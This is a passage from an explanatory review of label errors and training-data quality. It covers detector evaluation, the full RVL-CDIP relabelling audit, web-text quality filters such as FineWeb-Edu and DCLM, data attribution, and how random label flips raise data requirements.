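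CIFAR-100 allows a rough comparison between random label errors and crowdworkers' errors at almost the same noise rate. With 40% of labels changed at random, Pellegrino and colleagues report F1 scores of 92% for area under the margin and 71% for confident learning. On CIFAR-100N, where crowdworkers got about 40% of the labels wrong, Li and colleagues report 75% and 68%. The two studies used different models, which may explain part of the drop. The ranking of the detectors can also change. SimiFeat was one of the weakest on artificially mislabelled skin lesions but came second on CIFAR-100N, although the images were also different.

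Artificial tests can also make a detector look worse than it is, because any real errors it finds count as false alarms. Pellegrino and colleagues tested confident learning on CIFAR-100 with 10% of the labels changed. Its score rose from 50% to 58% after known errors were removed from the images, but they had also changed how they trained the model. People can avoid both problems by checking random samples of flagged and unflagged examples, as researchers did for ImageNet and SNLI.

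### When people disagree about the label

Even a perfect detector can identify a wrong label only if the example has a right one. Li and colleagues restrict their method to examples with a single correct label and leave disagreement between annotators to future work. When an example has several defensible labels, dataset creators can keep them all or use a written rule to choose one.

Suppose six of ten people call a comment sarcastic and four call it sincere. If the dataset records only "sarcastic", training pushes the probability of that label towards 100%. The alternative is to record the share $q_k$ of people who chose each label and minimise

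$$-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k.$$

For this comment, the loss is lowest when the model assigns 60% probability to "sarcastic" and 40% to "sincere". The model then learns to reflect the disagreement, and the minority's reading stays in the data. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) argued that such information makes image classifiers more robust. But it is expensive to collect, because estimating the shares precisely takes many annotators. With ten annotators, an observed 60% share is compatible with a true share of roughly 30% to 80%. Even with 50, the range is about 46% to 74%. CIFAR-10H, one of the datasets in *AQuA*, has 47 to 63 answers per image.

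The case for a single label is that people often disagree for reasons a dataset shouldn't preserve. Dermatologists may disagree about whether a photograph shows melanoma, but a tissue sample can settle the question, and the share of doctors who say "melanoma" is not the probability that the patient has it. People grading diabetic eye disease may be following different guidelines, and combining their answers would mix two standards. A written rule also lets us call a label wrong and measure a noise rate. But a rule can hide a real dispute by settling it arbitrarily. Rules also change. Goswami and colleagues point out that the medical definition of sepsis has kept changing, so labels in older datasets may no longer match current guidelines.

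The way a dataset combines people's answers can change its noise rate. In CIFAR-10N, three people labelled each photograph. Taking the majority answer gives an error rate of 9%, while choosing a wrong answer whenever anyone gave one gives 40%. If a dataset keeps each person's answer and the instructions they followed, later users can combine the answers differently or train on all of them. Goswami and colleagues note that individual answers are seldom available, even when several experts labelled each example.

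## What happened when every label in one large dataset was checked?

The estimates of missed errors in earlier sections come from small samples of unflagged examples, only 50 for SNLI. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, an October 2026 audit by Stefan Larson and Kevin Leach, a team checked all 400,000 labels in a widely used dataset and found about 10.5% of them wrong. Larson and Leach could then measure missed errors directly, by testing how many of the wrong labels in the test set confident learning would have found.

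RVL-CDIP consists of scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letter, invoice and resume, with about 25,000 pages in each. The pages come from documents that US tobacco companies had to release in lawsuits. Researchers train document classifiers on 320,000 of the pages, use 40,000 for validation and test on the other 40,000. The best published score is 98.8%.

### Writing the missing criteria

The makers of RVL-CDIP never published definitions of the categories. The labels came with the archive, where library staff had probably assigned them.

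Larson, Lim and Leach (2023) defined the categories in *On Evaluation of Document Classification with RVL-CDIP* by reading 1,000 training pages from each one and describing what they found. When a kind of document appeared in two categories, they generally assigned it to the one where it was more common. For example, scanned cheques made up 8.8% of the budget pages and 3.8% of the invoice pages, so cheques count as budgets.

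This keeps the criteria close to the existing labels, but it makes some errors a matter of convention. A cheque labelled "invoice" is wrong only because more of the other cheques were labelled "budget". A different team could reasonably define some categories differently, especially letters and memos.

### Two years of checking

Seven undergraduate volunteers checked the labels over about two years. Each batch contained 1,000 pages with the same label, along with the criteria for that category. The volunteer answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether each page met the criteria. The project lead then rechecked every "no" and "unsure", but only a sample of the "yes" answers. This could remove most false alarms but would leave many missed errors, so the true error rate under these criteria is probably higher than 10.5%.

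To measure agreement, several people rated the same 1,500 pages. Their Fleiss's kappa, a version of the kappa described earlier that allows more than two raters, was 0.74. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

If each rater accepted 85% of the labels, two raters would agree on about 75% of pages by chance, and a kappa of 0.74 would mean that they actually agreed on about 93%. A kappa of 0.74 is usually considered substantial agreement, but disagreement on 7% of pages is large when the error rate is only about 10%, so the second look mattered. The 1,500 pages also came from only five categories, including letters and memos. None were budgets, invoices, questionnaires or forms, which had the highest error rates after letters.

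Larson and Leach write that people inspected all 400,000 pages. Other accounts of the project describe a greater role for software. According to *Revisiting RVL-CDIP*, a co-author's project page, software picked out unusual pages and people checked those.

### Half of the wrong labels had no right answer

The reviewers sorted the errors into pages that fit none of the 16 categories, pages that belong in a different category, and pages that fit several. The table shows some of the categories:

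| Recorded label | Fits no category | Belongs in another | Fits several | All errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Letter | 15.3% | 15.5% | 0.4% | 31.3% |
| Budget | 4.9% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 17.4% |
| Invoice | 5.8% | 8.5% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Form | 4.5% | 3.6% | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| Memo | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| Resume | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| All 16 categories | 5.2% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 10.5% |

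The correct label for another 1.0% of pages was still unclear after the second look. Only 15,366 pages, just over a third of the errors, received a corrected label. Almost half of the errors were on pages that fit no category, so they can be fixed only by removing the pages or adding new categories.

The overall error rate does not depend heavily on the disputed boundary between letters and memos. The reviewers moved 3,253 pages from letter to memo and 92 from memo to letter. Counting the original labels on all these pages as correct would lower the error rate from 10.5% to about 9.7%.

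Tobacco3482, a smaller dataset from the same archive, has similar problems. *Label errors in Tobacco3482* (2024) reports that 11.7% of its pages should have a different label or no label. Because the two datasets share a source, this is weak evidence about datasets from elsewhere.

### The sample came within about a point

Before the full review, Larson and colleagues estimated the error rate from 16,000 pages, 1,000 per category. They found that 8.1% had the wrong label or fit no category, and a further 1.7% fit several categories. In the full review, the first figure was 9.0% for the training pages and 9.2% for the test pages. The 2023 paper describes the sample as test pages and the 2026 audit describes it as training pages, but in either case the estimate was about one percentage point lower than the full review's figure.

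Random sampling would explain only about 0.4 points of the gap between the sample and the full review. Nearly all of the gap comes from letters, where the error rate rose from 16.9% in the sample to 30.8% in the full review. The share of letters that belonged in another category barely changed, from 13.5% to 15.5%, but the share that fit no category rose from 3.4% to 15.3%. The reviewers therefore probably became stricter about what counts as a letter. Larson and Leach suggest that people notice more borderline pages when they read a whole category, and that some patterns appear only across many pages. For example, press releases occur under both "news article" and "presentation", but more often under "presentation".

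The full count also changed. Larson, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Revising RVL-CDIP*, reported an error rate of 12% in June. The October figure was 10.5%, or 11.5% even with the unsure pages included. The sample was good enough for someone who only needs the overall error rate, since it came within about a percentage point of the full count after checking 4% as many pages, but it could not supply corrected labels for the rest of the dataset.

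### Confident learning found less than a quarter of the errors

Larson and Leach ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, using predictions from eleven models trained on the original training labels. They counted unsure pages as wrong, which gave 4,719 wrong labels, the 11.8% mentioned earlier. The table shows the results for five of the models, including those with the lowest and highest estimates, averaged over three training runs:

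| Model | Test accuracy | Estimated error rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet (image) | 89.3% | 4.5% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| VGG-16 (image) | 91.3% | 6.0% | 42.6% | 22.8% |
| BERT (text) | 92.3% | 5.3% | 47.6% | 22.5% |
| LayoutLM (text and layout) | 93.4% | 4.5% | 52.1% | 20.6% |
| LayoutLMv3 (image, text and layout) | 94.8% | 2.0% | 57.1% | 10.5% |

LayoutLMv3, the most accurate model, gave the lowest estimate and found the fewest errors. It flagged about 880 pages, and about 500 of those had wrong labels. Flagging every page whose predicted category differed from its label worked better, with a recall of 23.5% to 38.4% and similar precision.

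The flags still helped find some errors quickly. When Larson and Leach ranked the pages by how suspect their labels seemed, between 35% and 40% of the top 4,719 had wrong labels, about three times the share in a random selection.

The flags were a poor guide to which categories had the most errors:

| Recorded label | Wrong in the review | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Letter | 30.7% | 5.6% | 68.5% | 12.3% |
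| Budget | 21.3% | 5.2% | 63.5% | 14.9% |
| Form | 16.5% | 10.6% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| Email | 11.1% | 0.8% | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| Presentation | 6.3% | 9.0% | 29.3% | 40.2% |
| Specification | 3.4% | 3.5% | 37.2% | 36.0% |

Someone relying on the flags would have started with forms and thought presentations were worse than letters. For specifications, the flagged share almost matched the true error rate, but only because false alarms offset missed errors.

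### Why the models agreed with the wrong labels

Larson and Leach attribute the low recall to systematic errors, which a model can learn as a pattern. For example, 84% of the 3,878 documents whose label changed from "letter" were memos.

The direction of the errors can't be the whole explanation, because confident learning allows for one class being mistaken for another. By the review's counts, roughly one memo in eight had the label "letter". If those memos were a random selection, a good model would still predict "memo" for them, and the method could flag them. Some errors also went in both directions. The reviewers moved 1,846 pages from invoice to budget and 1,499 from budget to invoice, yet confident learning found only about 15% of the errors in each category.

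The models seem to have learned which particular pages would have wrong labels. On the 1,166 test pages that received a corrected label, LayoutLMv3 predicted the old label 76% of the time and the corrected one 16% of the time. The published score of 98.8% also implies this. A model with that score disagrees with the recorded label on only 480 test pages, but 3,677 test pages are labeled with the wrong category or fit no category, so it must have reproduced at least 87% of those labels.

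A model can repeat a wrong label from the test set if the training set contains a near-duplicate of the page with the same wrong label. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test pages have a near-duplicate among the training pages, either another scan of the same page or the same form filled in differently. Among the test pages with a corrected label, 48% have one. *Modular Multimodal Architecture for Document Classification* (2019) had already noted that the same image could appear in both the training and test sets, and in more than one category.

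To find the near-duplicates, software picked the ten most similar training pages for each test page and compared the text and visual details of each pair. On 1,472 pairs that people had judged, it made no false matches and found 83% of the true ones, so the real share of near-duplicates is probably higher than the measured one. Randomly splitting the data again would not help, because the validation pages have almost the same rate of near-duplicates.

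Models can also use the identification codes stamped on about 92% of the pages during the lawsuits. A classifier given only features such as the codes' position and digits chose the recorded category 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. For example, nearly all the codes on handwritten pages begin with a 5. Similar documents may have received neighbouring numbers because they came from the same files.

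Models relied on the codes most where the label was doubtful. Erasing the codes lowered the accuracy of image models by 12 to 18 percentage points on test pages that fit no category, fit several or whose category remained uncertain, compared with only 2 to 4 points on the other pages.

This is strong evidence that confident learning can fail badly when a model can predict the errors, though it comes from one unusual archive. Larson and Leach used the software's default settings for their main results, but three other filters in the same package also found only 9% to 25% of the errors.

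### Accuracy after the corrections

Larson and Leach retrained 13 models on pages with corrected labels and no identification codes, and tested them on similarly corrected pages without known near-duplicates in the training set. Their accuracy was 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than on the original dataset. Correcting labels raised the scores, while removing near-duplicates and codes lowered them:

| Model | Original | Test labels corrected | Training labels corrected too | All three faults removed |
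|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 (image) | 90.9% | 91.7% | 94.3% | 92.1% |
| RoBERTa (text) | 92.5% | 93.6% | 96.0% | 94.1% |
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8% | 94.6% | 97.5% | 96.5% |

LayoutLMv3 scored slightly lower when only the test labels changed, because predictions that matched the old label errors no longer counted as correct. Part of the gain in the later columns comes from an easier test, since the correction also removed 3,553 pages that did not clearly belong to one category.

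The gains were larger on 1,002 documents from other sources, most of them newer than those in RVL-CDIP. Training on corrected labels raised the accuracy of the seven image models by 10 to 16 points and LayoutLMv3's from 83.7% to 97.2%. Almost all of LayoutLMv3's gain came from 176 handwritten pages. It classified 16% to 31% of these correctly after training on the original labels and 93% after training on the corrected ones. The auditors labelled the new documents by their own criteria, which may favour models trained on their corrections, although they included only clear examples of each category.

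## How is quality estimated for text that has no labels?

The review of RVL-CDIP was possible because every page had a recorded category to check. The web pages that language models learn from have no categories, and the closest thing to a label is the next token. Methods for finding label errors work poorly on tokens because there is rarely a single right next token. Many words can follow "For breakfast I had", so a probability of 2% for "porridge" does not indicate a mistake. An improbable word may be a typing error or the only new fact on the page. Dataset cartography also requires following the same example over several epochs, but *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) points out that training on web text typically takes only one pass or a few.

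Developers score each document for a property they expect good text to have, such as a tidy layout or a resemblance to an encyclopedia. They then train models on the documents with good scores to test whether the score is useful.

### Rules about layout and repetition

The simplest scores are counts. One rule keeps a page only if it contains at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight common English words, such as "the" and "with". When Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied this rule to a random sample of Common Crawl in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, it removed about half the text.

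People have mostly chosen such rules by looking at pages. Penedo and colleagues used a more systematic method for FineWeb, an English dataset of 15 trillion tokens. They had tried removing duplicates across 96 crawls, starting with the newest, and found that the 10% of a 2013 crawl that survived was worse than the 90% they had removed. The surviving pages had more adverts and lists of keywords, perhaps because good pages stay online and turn up again in later crawls. This accident gave them a better and a worse version of the same crawl. They calculated over 50 statistics for both, looked for values that were much more common in the worse version, and turned these into 16 candidate rules. After training models on the filtered data, they kept three:

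| Remove a document if | Tokens removed |
|---|---:|
| At most 12% of its lines end in punctuation | 10.1% |
| At least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines | 12.5% |
| At least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters | 3.7% |

Together, the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. They favour the layout of ordinary prose, so a poem with short, unpunctuated lines would fail two of them.

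### Perplexity under a reference model

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If a document has $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The perplexity is about 2.8, the same as if each token were one of about 2.8 equally likely options. If the last token is instead a rare surname with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to 11.2.

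To use perplexity as a filter, developers train a small reference model on text they trust, calculate the perplexity of every web document and keep those with low values. CC100, the dataset whose models did best in the comparison with human ratings described earlier, used a reference model trained on Wikipedia. The filter favours text that the reference model predicts well, so it can penalise slang, unusual names and new subjects, and can give an excellent score to a page that repeats one sentence. For HPLT v2, Burchell and colleagues replaced the language-model scores used in the previous release with simpler criteria that are easier to interpret.

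### Classifiers trained on examples of good text

A quality classifier learns to separate examples that someone has chosen as good from ordinary web pages, then scores every document by how closely it resembles the good examples. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with several others. In the project, known as DCLM and a text counterpart to DataComp, which covers images, researchers select data from a pool of 240 trillion tokens and train a model on their selection with a fixed recipe.

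The best filter in the study used fastText, a fast program that classifies text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were good examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The other half were random web pages that had passed a set of rules. The table shows the scores of models with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 22 tasks, where 0 is the score for guessing and 100 is perfect.

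| How the data was chosen | Score |
|---|---:|
| Rules and deduplication only | 27.5 |
| Pages that other pages are likely to link to | 26.1 |
| Pages that a language model judged helpful | 28.6 |
| Pages with low perplexity | 29.0 |
| Pages that the fastText classifier scored highest | 30.2 |

The choice of good examples strongly affects the results. In a test with the same kind of classifier, models of about 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 when the good examples were the instructions and Reddit posts, and 35.7 when they came from Wikipedia. A model of that size trained on RefinedWeb, which was filtered with rules and deduplication but no quality classifier, scored 36.9.

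Later projects choose the examples differently. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines the DCLM classifier with a second one, trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model rated as educational. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a method that checks whether candidate examples improve a trained model and uses only those that do.

When almost all of the text is bad, a classifier can also look accurate by rejecting everything, as with the Javanese lines described earlier. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) tested three classifiers for Arabic against human judgments. On one set of pages, two of them had high accuracy but an F1 score of 0, because they did not correctly identify any good pages.

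### Ratings by a language model

A large language model can rate pages directly, but running it on trillions of tokens takes too much compute. Penedo and colleagues therefore had one rate a sample and trained a smaller model to predict its ratings. Llama 3 70B scored 460,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding points as a page met successive criteria. They instructed it to focus on school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages, such as research abstracts. The smaller model learned from 410,000 of these ratings and then scored all of FineWeb in 6,000 GPU hours. Pages that scored at least 3 became FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of FineWeb.

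On the remaining 50,000 pages, the cheaper model had an F1 score of 82%. This measures its agreement with Llama, so Llama's consistent mistakes count as correct.

FineWeb-Edu covers only English. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tests quality classifiers on FineWeb2, a multilingual successor to FineWeb. The evaluation included reading the 25 highest- and lowest-ranked samples for each classifier, then training 1-billion-parameter models on the filtered text.

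### Training identical models on competing datasets

Researchers can test a filter by training models that are identical except for their data and comparing the scores. To test the educational filter, Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. MMLU has four choices per question, so guessing gets about 25%, and the two models scored only about 8 and 12 points above that.

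Some differences between scores are due to luck. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models with 1 billion parameters on 25 datasets, three times each, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. For some datasets, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 percentage points on most tasks. If $\sigma$ is that standard deviation and each of two datasets gets $k$ runs, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is

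$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}.$$

With $\sigma$ = 2 and one run per dataset, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, so a gap of up to about 5.5 points could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a gap of one point would take at least 31 runs per dataset. The 11-point gain on ARC is well above 5.5 points. The 4-point gain on MMLU is less certain, though Penedo and colleagues had chosen benchmarks on which scores varied little between runs. Averaging many tasks also reduces the noise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not sufficiently explore variation between runs, so the gap of 0.4 between perplexity and the language model's judgments in the DCLM table is weak evidence that perplexity is better.

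Which dataset scores better can depend on the choice of benchmarks. A stricter cut-off for educational value improved results on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but Penedo and colleagues had to balance this against scores on tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. They also found that the model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting text from Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, while the model trained on FineWeb was better on general web pages, Reddit and tweets in African American English. Someone building a chatbot for casual conversation might reasonably choose FineWeb, despite its lower MMLU results.

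### Do the rankings hold for larger models?

Developers usually compare datasets by training small models on them, because training a large model on each would cost too much. Magnusson and colleagues tested how often this leads to the right choice, using 25 datasets. In about 80% of the 300 possible pairs, the dataset that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes were no more accurate for the same amount of computation.

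Some tests are much more useful than others for comparing datasets with small models. Scores on the easier ARC questions predicted the better dataset with very little computation, while scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were hardly any help. Measuring the probability a model gives to the right answer is often better than counting right answers. A small model may raise that probability from 20% to 24% without changing any of its choices, so its accuracy stays the same even though it has learned something.

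Li and colleagues compared ten ways of choosing data and found that results from smaller models agreed strongly with those from larger ones. The correlation with results at 7 billion parameters was 0.84 for models with about 400 million parameters and 0.98 for those with about 3 billion. However, both studies used the same training settings for every dataset at a given model size. In practice, developers adjust the settings to suit the data, and *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that this can change the ranking of the datasets.

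The most important setting was the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. In one comparison, the DCLM dataset beat a version with stricter removal of repeated text, but a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the result. Wang and colleagues ranked 23 datasets with small models and compared the ranking with one from larger models whose settings were tuned separately for each dataset. With ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75. When they trained the small models at a learning rate well below the usual value, the correlation rose above 0.92, even though models trained this slowly learn little. The largest models in the study had only 1 billion parameters, and each was trained on its data only once.

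Mohri and colleagues argue that the advantage of filtering disappears with enough computation. They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The filters ranged from the rule about common words, which kept 50% of the text, to the full DCLM procedure, which kept 2%. They trained models of various sizes for many epochs and measured how well they predicted three other collections of text. Filtered data was better for small models, but for models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five filtered versions. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so lack of data must have hurt its results, but the unfiltered sample also beat the filters that kept around half of the text.

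The amount of computation this takes grows quickly with the size of the dataset. A standard estimate for the number of arithmetic operations in training is

$$C = 6MN,$$

where $M$ is the number of parameters and $N$ the number of tokens processed. The FineWeb-Edu test took about $3.6 \times 10^{21}$ operations per model. Mohri and colleagues project that the whole 240-trillion-token DCLM pool would overtake its rule-filtered version at about $10^{30}$, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. The projection extends far beyond their experiments, so it is much less certain than the results for small samples.

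*Introspective X Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern with documents sorted into quality tiers. Training on the top tier alone began to give worse results beyond $10^{21}$ operations, while adding lower tiers helped, especially in longer runs. The method marks each document with its tier instead of discarding weaker documents, so the model can learn to distinguish the tiers.

### Estimating the effect of one document

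Comparing whole datasets doesn't show which documents made the difference. Data attribution estimates how a model would change if one training example were missing. The direct method is to retrain the model without that example, as Feldman and Zhang did with their 2,000 ImageNet models. Influence functions calculate an estimate of the change without retraining.

Suppose training has found the parameters that give the lowest average loss on $n$ documents. Removing document $z$ would change the loss on a test text $t$ by approximately

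$$\Delta \ell(t) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla \ell(t)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z).$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell(z)$ lists how the loss on $z$ would change if each parameter moved slightly. The Hessian, $H$, describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the parameters move. Multiplying its inverse by $\nabla \ell(z)$ estimates how far the parameters would shift without $z$, and multiplying by $\nabla \ell(t)$ converts that shift into a change in the loss on $t$. A positive result means that removing $z$ would make predictions on $t$ worse, so $z$ was helpful.

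For example, a model with a single parameter is fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, with half the squared error as its loss. The best value is their average, 3. The formula can estimate how removing the 6 would change the loss on a test value of 2. The gradients are −3 for the 6 and 1 for the test value, and $H$ is 1, so the predicted change is −3/4, or −0.75. Removing the 6 actually moves the average to 2 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0, a change of −0.5. The formula correctly identifies the 6 as harmful but overstates the effect, because one example out of four is a large part of the data. The error shrinks as the dataset grows.

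For a language model, the main obstacle is the size of $H$, which has a row and a column for every parameter. With 1 billion parameters, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries and would fill about 2 million terabytes at two bytes per entry. Practical methods must approximate it, and they still need a gradient for every training document they score. Computing those gradients for the whole dataset takes about as much computation as another pass through the data. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which language models usually have not. Duplicates can also get misleadingly low scores. If a dataset has 50 copies of a useful article, removing one changes almost nothing, so each copy gets a low score even though removing all 50 would do harm.

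A cheaper approximation leaves out $H^{-1}$ and simply measures whether the training and test gradients point in the same direction. Wang and colleagues use this idea to explain their results. If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\ell$ now stands for the training loss, a single training step changes the test loss by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{test}} \cdot \nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla \ell^{\top} H_{\text{test}}\,\nabla \ell.$$

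The first term measures the agreement between the gradients, and the second depends on the curvature of the test loss. At very low learning rates the first term dominates, and the resulting rankings of datasets matched those of well-tuned larger models. At ordinary rates the second term can reverse the rankings. This is encouraging evidence that gradient agreement can be used to compare whole datasets of text, but it does not show that the scores of individual documents are accurate. Checking those scores would be difficult, because removing one document from billions has a far smaller effect than the variation between training runs.

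Training dynamics offer another way to score individual examples. According to Lago and colleagues, Mekala and colleagues (2024) measured difficulty by how quickly a model learned each example, and showed that a small model's results could be used to select a smaller training set for a larger model. For unlabeled text, one can save copies of the small model during training and record how the loss on each document falls across them. But the small model must not be too weak, as the MultiNLI experiment with TinyBERT showed.

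### Do classifiers measure quality or a favoured style?

Classifiers that score the quality of a page seem to respond to its style as well as its content. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% or 7% of the pages (the paper gives both figures) moved from below the cut-off of 3 to above it. Two similar classifiers gave larger average increases, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

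This is good evidence that style affects the score, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the rewriting may have introduced mistakes or made some pages clearer and therefore more educational. Part of the problem comes from the language model whose ratings the classifier was trained to imitate. People who applied the same criteria to 100 pages gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than a Llama model did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on typical pages could be smaller.

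Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, question whether these filters select text like the good examples. They trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections, using several sets of good examples. As the selections got stricter, scores on school science questions generally improved. But for most of the sets, the models got better at predicting the good examples only at first, and then got worse.

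The reason is that a classifier compares two frequencies. If $p_{\text{good}}(x)$ is how common a document is among the good examples and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ how common it is on the web, the ideal classifier gives it the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}.$$

Suppose explanatory articles make up 20% of the good examples and 10% of the web, while worked exercises make up 2% and 0.2%. The articles score 0.67 and the exercises 0.91. A strict filter would keep the exercises and drop the articles, even though the good examples contain ten times as many articles as exercises. The filter therefore selects the text least like the ordinary web. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the filter's main value is removing bad text, and that this can work better than training on text like the good examples. In one experiment, they built a large dataset of text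 like the good examples and used it as the good examples for a second round of filtering. A model trained on the filtered text scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the large dataset.

They also propose a test of whether a score measures quality. If one dataset is a cleaner version of another, a model trained on the cleaner one should learn faster and so predict even the dirtier text better. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by shuffling the tokens in some documents. It did not hold for datasets ranked by a classifier, which suggests that a low-scoring page is often a different kind of text rather than a worse version of a high-scoring one.

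*Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German, provides evidence that filters can select for content. Models trained on text chosen for its educational value or density of information gave better answers than models trained on random text, and still did after further training to follow instructions. A model with 350 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of dense text beat one with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of random text, using about 30% less computation. Text chosen for its resemblance to instruction datasets did worse than the dense text, which suggests that copying the format of good answers is not enough. This seems to conflict with DCLM, where instructions were among the best examples, but the two studies used different languages, instruction datasets and model sizes. Neither study changed the style while keeping the content fixed. A more direct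 test would train one model on the original pages and another on rewritten versions with the same facts.

Filtering by quality score changes the mix of subjects and voices in a dataset. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu had a much larger share of pages on education, history and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, law, entertainment, travel and property. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites research showing that quality classifiers may remove good text written in dialect, colloquial language or the speech of particular social groups. A clear explanation of boiler repair in a plumber's everyday language could therefore score lower than a vague encyclopedia entry on boilers.

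## How much does noise harm the model trained on it?

The harm depends more on whether the errors are random or systematic than on how many there are. More data can make up for random errors, but if it contains the same systematic errors, it only reinforces the wrong answers the model learns.

### Noisy datasets that worked

The best-known case for tolerating noise is ALIGN, an image-text model from Google. Jia and colleagues (2021) trained it on 1.8 billion images and their alt text, with much lighter filtering than Google had used for Conceptual Captions. Without training on ImageNet's labels, ALIGN classified 76.4% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, about the same as CLIP's 76.2%. Jia and colleagues then trained smaller models on random samples of the ALIGN data. A sample of 3 million pairs gave much worse results than the 3 million cleaner pairs in Conceptual Captions, but a sample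 of 12 million gave better ones. Four times as much data more than made up for the noise, though the datasets also differed in other ways, such as Conceptual Captions' replacement of names with general words.

Rolnick and colleagues (2017) trained a model on handwritten digits with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one, and it still got over 90% of the test digits right. The model could learn from this data because the correct label was still the most common one for each digit. With ten classes, a tenth of random labels are right by chance, so 101 labels for a picture of a 7 include about 11 sevens and 10 of each of the other digits. The right label is only one percentage point ahead, but a model can detect that difference with enough data.

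### What random flips cost

The cost is easiest to calculate for labels with two values, written +1 and −1. If $y$ is the true label and every label has the same chance $r$ of being flipped, the recorded label $\tilde{y}$ is on average

$$E[\tilde{y} \mid y] = (1-r)\,y + r\,(-y) = (1-2r)\,y.$$

Flips at 25% therefore halve the signal, and flips at 50% remove it entirely.

Suppose people prefer the politer of two answers 60% of the time. In 100 correctly labelled comparisons, the standard error of that share is about 5 percentage points, so 60% is two standard errors above an even split. If 25% of the labels are flipped, the expected share falls to 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55%, only one standard error above 50%. It would take 400 comparisons to get back to two standard errors, because halving the standard error requires four times as much data.

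In general, the signal shrinks by a factor of $1-2r$ while the random scatter stays about the same. Since scatter falls with the square root of the number of examples, matching $n_0$ clean examples takes about

$$n = \frac{n_0}{(1-2r)^2}.$$

| Labels flipped | Signal left | Data needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 25% | 50% | 4 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
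| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

The formula is most accurate when the clean labels are split almost evenly. If 90% of the clean labels agreed and 25% of labels were then flipped, estimating the original share as precisely as with clean labels would take about nine times as much data, rather than the four times the formula gives.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) derives the same dependence for training language models on people's preferences. The data needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2r)^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the model has difficulty telling the two kinds of example apart. If the examples are plentiful and easy to tell apart, the error can stay near zero until the flip rate approaches 50%. To test this, Im and Li fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about how an AI might behave, with 0% to 50% of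 the labels flipped. Accuracy held up longer on the set where the model's embeddings of the two kinds of example were further apart. A smaller model, whose embeddings of the two kinds were closer together, was less robust on both sets.

### Errors that more data does not cancel

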